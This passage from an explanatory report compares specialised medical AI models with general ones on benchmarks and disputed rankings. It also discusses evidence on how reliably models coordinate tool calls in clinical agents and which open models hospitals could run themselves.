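| Realistic health conversations | 77.0 to 88.0 | 62.6 | 61.3 |

The general models also did better on real questions from physicians. Their lead on licensing questions may not mean much, because Jeong describes the specialised and general systems as statistically indistinguishable on that test. The gap on health conversations is much larger.

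The result is disputed. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, ranking OpenEvidence first, so the order may depend on the questions and on who judges the answers. The journalist Simon Spichak, describing the controversy in a medical journal, points out that there are few independent evaluations and little evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

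The hallucination study and the product comparison had models answer questions, and neither tested coordination. They didn't measure whether the models chose the right tool, filled in its parameters correctly, noticed incomplete replies or reported failed calls. A model can know a great deal of medicine and still send MedSAM the wrong image. The products are also complete systems that search medical literature, so their scores can't show whether a weakness comes from the model, the search or the instructions.

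The most relevant evidence is the comparison of GPT-4, Llama and Mixtral in the oncology agent. With the same tools, between five and 56 of the required calls ran, depending on the model. All three are general models, so the comparison shows that the choice of coordinator matters, but not whether medical training helps. TxAgent far outscored two models of the same size that had learned only general tool use, which suggests that training on tool calls may matter more than training on medical text. A direct test of medical training would run MedGemma and a general model of the same size on the 20 patients and count the missed and failed calls.

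Ferber and colleagues consider GPT-4 unsuitable for real patients because hospitals would have to send patient data to a company's servers. They suggest open models that a hospital could run itself, including medical models and models trained for tool use, such as Hermes-3. However, a small version of Hermes-3 had the highest fabrication rate in Gurram's tests.
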